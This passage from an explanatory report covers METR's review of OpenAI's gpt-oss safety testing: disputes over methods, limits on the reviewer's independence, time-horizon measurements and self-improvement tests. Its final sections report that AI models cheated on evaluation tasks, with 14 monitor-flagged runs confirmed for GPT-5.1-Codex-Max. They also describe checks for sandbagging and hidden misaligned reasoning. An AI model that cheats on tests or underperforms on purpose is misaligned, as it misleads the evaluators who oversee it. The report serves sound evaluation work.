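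#### The urgent requests that OpenAI declined

OpenAI does not say who made the three urgent requests that it declined. None of them is among METR's six.

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to use "best-of-N" in all the evaluations, having the model produce several candidates and keeping the best. OpenAI replied that it had done some of this elsewhere and expected little gain from rerunning everything. The hacking results support that expectation, since choosing among several next steps raised scores by no more than four points. There is less evidence that the gain would be small on the protocol tests.

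OpenAI was also asked to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI conceded that the test has limitations but said it provides a unique signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. It added that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. METR had also questioned the role of ProtocolQA, but it asked OpenAI to justify and strengthen the test. Without ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench would have been the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which gpt-oss fell clearly short of the experts.

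The remaining request concerned people who use open and closed models together. Someone could use a closed model for most of a task and turn to an open one only when the closed model refuses. The reviewer apparently wanted a combined score showing how well an open model fills those gaps. OpenAI answered that closed models hardly ever refuse its biology tests, apart from the long-form questions, so the score would reveal little about real malicious tasks. This is true, but it exposes a weakness in the tests, because if the questions are harmless enough for closed models to answer, they can't measure how much gpt-oss helps someone closed models have refused.

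### How independent the review was

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit. Its discussion of the criteria for High had referred to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove that reference because OpenAI considers the content of such drafts confidential.

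The edit affected the one urgent request that METR considered unresolved. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI's account of its criteria became clearer or vaguer between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI did approve a post that criticises the company for keeping the thresholds secret, so it evidently did not block all criticism. But a reviewer who needs approval may hold back some points from the start, and outsiders can't know whether METR did.

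OpenAI says it reviews outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its published sample contract terms go further and require the company's written approval before an assessor publishes or discloses anything. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find, but METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies.

METR did not confirm that the method can show how dangerous an attacker could make the model, although OpenAI's phrase "review and validate" suggests that it did. METR found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations, but this does not establish that the fine-tuning brought out the worst that gpt-oss could do.

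Until METR published its post, the public had only OpenAI's account of how it had responded. The post made the disagreement over criteria public. Four weeks later, OpenAI cited the gpt-oss review as an example of the value of "methodological confirmation". It wrote that the process had addressed the "decision-relevant gaps" the assessors had found, but by METR's account one of the most important was still open.

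METR had better terms when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Anthropic shared the unredacted report, let METR interview key employees and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR could therefore tell readers what kind of information was missing and whether the omissions were justified, whereas in the gpt-oss post it could say only that it had removed a comparison of drafts.

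Terms for outside review have improved since then, but unevenly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve METR's public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though each could redact its own information or withdraw without public notice. In June 2026, METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model still needed OpenAI's approval, and METR (2026) warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

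## What was measured about the model's autonomous ability

Separately from its review, METR ran gpt-oss on its own tasks and estimated the model's time horizon at about 42 minutes. This means that gpt-oss, working by itself, should complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert that long. Its time horizon was well below those of OpenAI's best closed models and somewhat above those of the other open models METR had tested.

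METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, lists gpt-oss as added on 6 August 2025, the day after its release. The same entry includes GPT-5, which came out on 7 August, so the dates may be slightly off. METR's *Evaluation reports* has no entry for gpt-oss, so readers have little more than the estimate. The 42-minute estimate comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which reprints METR's figures and gives an interval of 19 to 82 minutes. The reprinted figures seem reliable, since those for GPT-5 and the DeepSeek models match METR's own.

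### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow worker, and uses expert estimates where it has no reliable times. The professionals don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee. Someone who already knew the code would need less time.

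METR then gives the model the same tasks through a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and feeds back the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* puts the number of runs at about eight per task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s\log_2(h/t)}}$$

where *P*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *s* is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles.

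Suppose a hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, and the chance falls to 23%. For an 80% chance, the task has to be 2.31 halvings below the horizon, or about 12 minutes long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found a similar drop in real models, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons.

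The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can run unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Even when a model has a 50% chance of success overall, its chance varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

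METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work because a computer has to be able to score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. So 42 minutes probably overstates what gpt-oss could do in an ordinary software job.

### How gpt-oss compares with other models

In June 2025, METR reported on four DeepSeek and two Qwen models, all with open weights. The table compares gpt-oss with those models and several closed OpenAI models on METR's original set of 170 tasks.

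| Model | Weights | Release | Time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 137 | 67–271 |
| o3 | Closed | April 2025 | 91 | 46–163 |
| o4-mini | Closed | April 2025 | 77 | 35–151 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 42 | 19–82 |
| o1 | Closed | December 2024 | 39 | 18–84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open | May 2025 | 31 | 13–64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | January 2025 | 27 | 13–51 |
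| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Open | March 2025 | 23 | 12–41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | December 2024 | 18 | 9–34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Open | September 2024 | 5 | 2–10 |
| Qwen2-72B | Open | June 2024 | 2 | 1–5 |

The intervals are wide mainly because METR has few tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks often leaves an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. But the models all attempted the same tasks, so they share most of that error. If the tasks happen to suit AI, every model's horizon goes up. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest, although a gap as small as the one between gpt-oss and o1 is little evidence of a real difference.

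gpt-oss came close to o4-mini on OpenAI's benchmarks, yet its horizon is only a little over half as long. These results fit together better than they seem to. In Epoch AI's copy of the data, gpt-oss has an average score of 57% on METR's tasks and o4-mini has 64%, a gap of seven points, much like the one on OpenAI's test of fixing software problems. Because the curve is fairly flat, a modest difference in success rates turns into a large difference in minutes.

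By this measure, gpt-oss was about six to eight months behind the best closed models. It fell between o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025 with a horizon of 56 minutes. It was ahead of every open model METR had measured by then, but METR had not measured Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, two of the models OpenAI had compared it with. OpenAI found that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the open frontier in biology, but METR's figures don't show whether the same was true of autonomous software work. Any lead gpt-oss had was brief, because Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from November 2025, reached 54 minutes.

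It is unclear how hard METR tried to bring out gpt-oss's full ability. METR spent about one working day on each of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than on some earlier models, and warned that a better scaffold might improve their performance considerably. With an open model, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs it correctly. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own message format and warns that the model needs this format to perform at its best. For example, the software should remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. A host or scaffold that handled the format incorrectly could lower the score.

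METR later enlarged the test to 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and the estimate for o3 from 94 to 121. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, not including gpt-oss, so the 42-minute estimate for gpt-oss is comparable only with others from the original version.

By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and METR's tasks can no longer measure them well. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, none takes over 30, and METR timed people on just five of those 31. A very strong model's estimate therefore depends on a handful of long tasks, many with guessed durations. This problem doesn't affect the estimate for gpt-oss, because it fails many of the shorter tasks.

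### OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement

OpenAI tested the released version of gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the category closest to METR's measure, in three ways:

- SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from software projects. The model gets the code and a description of the fault, and must fix it without seeing the tests that will check its work. OpenAI used 477 of these problems and found that all its models performed similarly.
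- In the pull-request test, the model tries to reproduce changes that OpenAI's own employees made to the company's code, and hidden tests grade the result. gpt-oss scored two percentage points below o4-mini.
- PaperBench requires a model to replicate AI research papers from scratch, including writing the code and running the experiments. OpenAI used ten papers and gave the model one attempt at each, without web browsing. It published the scores only in a chart.

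OpenAI reports that o3 and o4-mini were still the best models on all three tests. The pull-request test seems the most relevant, because OpenAI defines High in this category by comparison with a research engineer. But a research engineer also has to decide what is worth changing, and the test covers only changes that somebody has already specified.

*GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*, a page on Princeton University's leaderboard for AI agents, also provides a little outside evidence on research tasks. It lists scores of 11% and 9%, with two scaffolds, on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers from their code. Both scores are low, but they don't show what the model could do with a scaffold built for it.

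### Why OpenAI did not fine-tune for this category

Wallace and colleagues say they left self-improvement out of the malicious fine-tuning because the model was not close to High and a modest amount of further training was unlikely to improve its skills as an agent much.

The first reason is strong. Wallace and colleagues describe even the best models of the time as "solidly below" High in this category, and o3's horizon was more than twice that of gpt-oss. A trial in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also supports it. Experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer when METR let them use AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The best models then had horizons of about an hour. Work at an AI company is different, and newcomers to a project might have gained more. Still, it seems unlikely that a model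 with a shorter horizon could have helped each researcher as much as an extra engineer would.

OpenAI did not test the second reason. The DeepSeek models allow a rough check, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further and then updated both. METR's estimate was 18 minutes for the original V3, 23 for the updated V3, 27 for the original R1 and 31 for the updated R1, a total gain of about two thirds. The same gain would raise the estimate for gpt-oss to about 71 minutes, still below the estimate for o3.

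This comparison could mislead in either direction. gpt-oss had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, so it may have had less left to gain than V3, but DeepSeek wasn't trying to maximise scores on tasks like METR's. OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment gives its argument some support, since that training hardly helped and most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks. But the experiment used only 264 puzzles, and an attacker would find far more training material for software engineering, where programs often come with tests that can grade a model's work automatically.

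OpenAI's decision looks reasonable because the time horizon of gpt-oss would have reached only 84 minutes even if fine-tuning had doubled it. The claim that training would help little is plausible but unproven, and OpenAI already had the software to check it.

METR would have been a good judge of this argument, but the review did not cover it, and none of METR's six urgent recommendations concerned self-improvement.

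### What METR could do with GPT-5

METR had much better evidence about GPT-5, which it evaluated before release that summer. It ran its own tests, read some of the model's reasoning traces and sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about how the company had trained the model. METR reports that an AI review of the traces helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

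In November 2025 METR published an evaluation of a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that relied on the same kinds of evidence. That evidence changed the results in ways a reviewer could not have found from a description of the test alone. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimated horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also found seven faulty tasks, and removing them raised its main estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold instead of METR's, the horizon was under an hour.

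The checklist covered things that METR couldn't learn from testing. For instance, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or trained the model directly to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these answers. OpenAI also had to approve the report, as it did with the review of gpt-oss, so METR was no more independent despite its deeper access to the model.

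METR concluded from its GPT-5 evaluation that modest further development was unlikely to create serious risks from AI automating AI research, or from AI surviving and copying itself outside human control. This is indirect evidence that gpt-oss is also unlikely to pose these risks, since its time horizon is less than a third as long as GPT-5's. It isn't evidence about biological weapons or hacking, the dangerous areas in which OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss.

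Because gpt-oss-120b's weights are public, METR no longer needs OpenAI's permission for much of this work. Anyone can run the model on new tasks and read its full reasoning. They can also fine-tune it for software engineering to test OpenAI's second reason. But only OpenAI can provide the versions it retrained for biology and cybersecurity, or explain how it trained the original.
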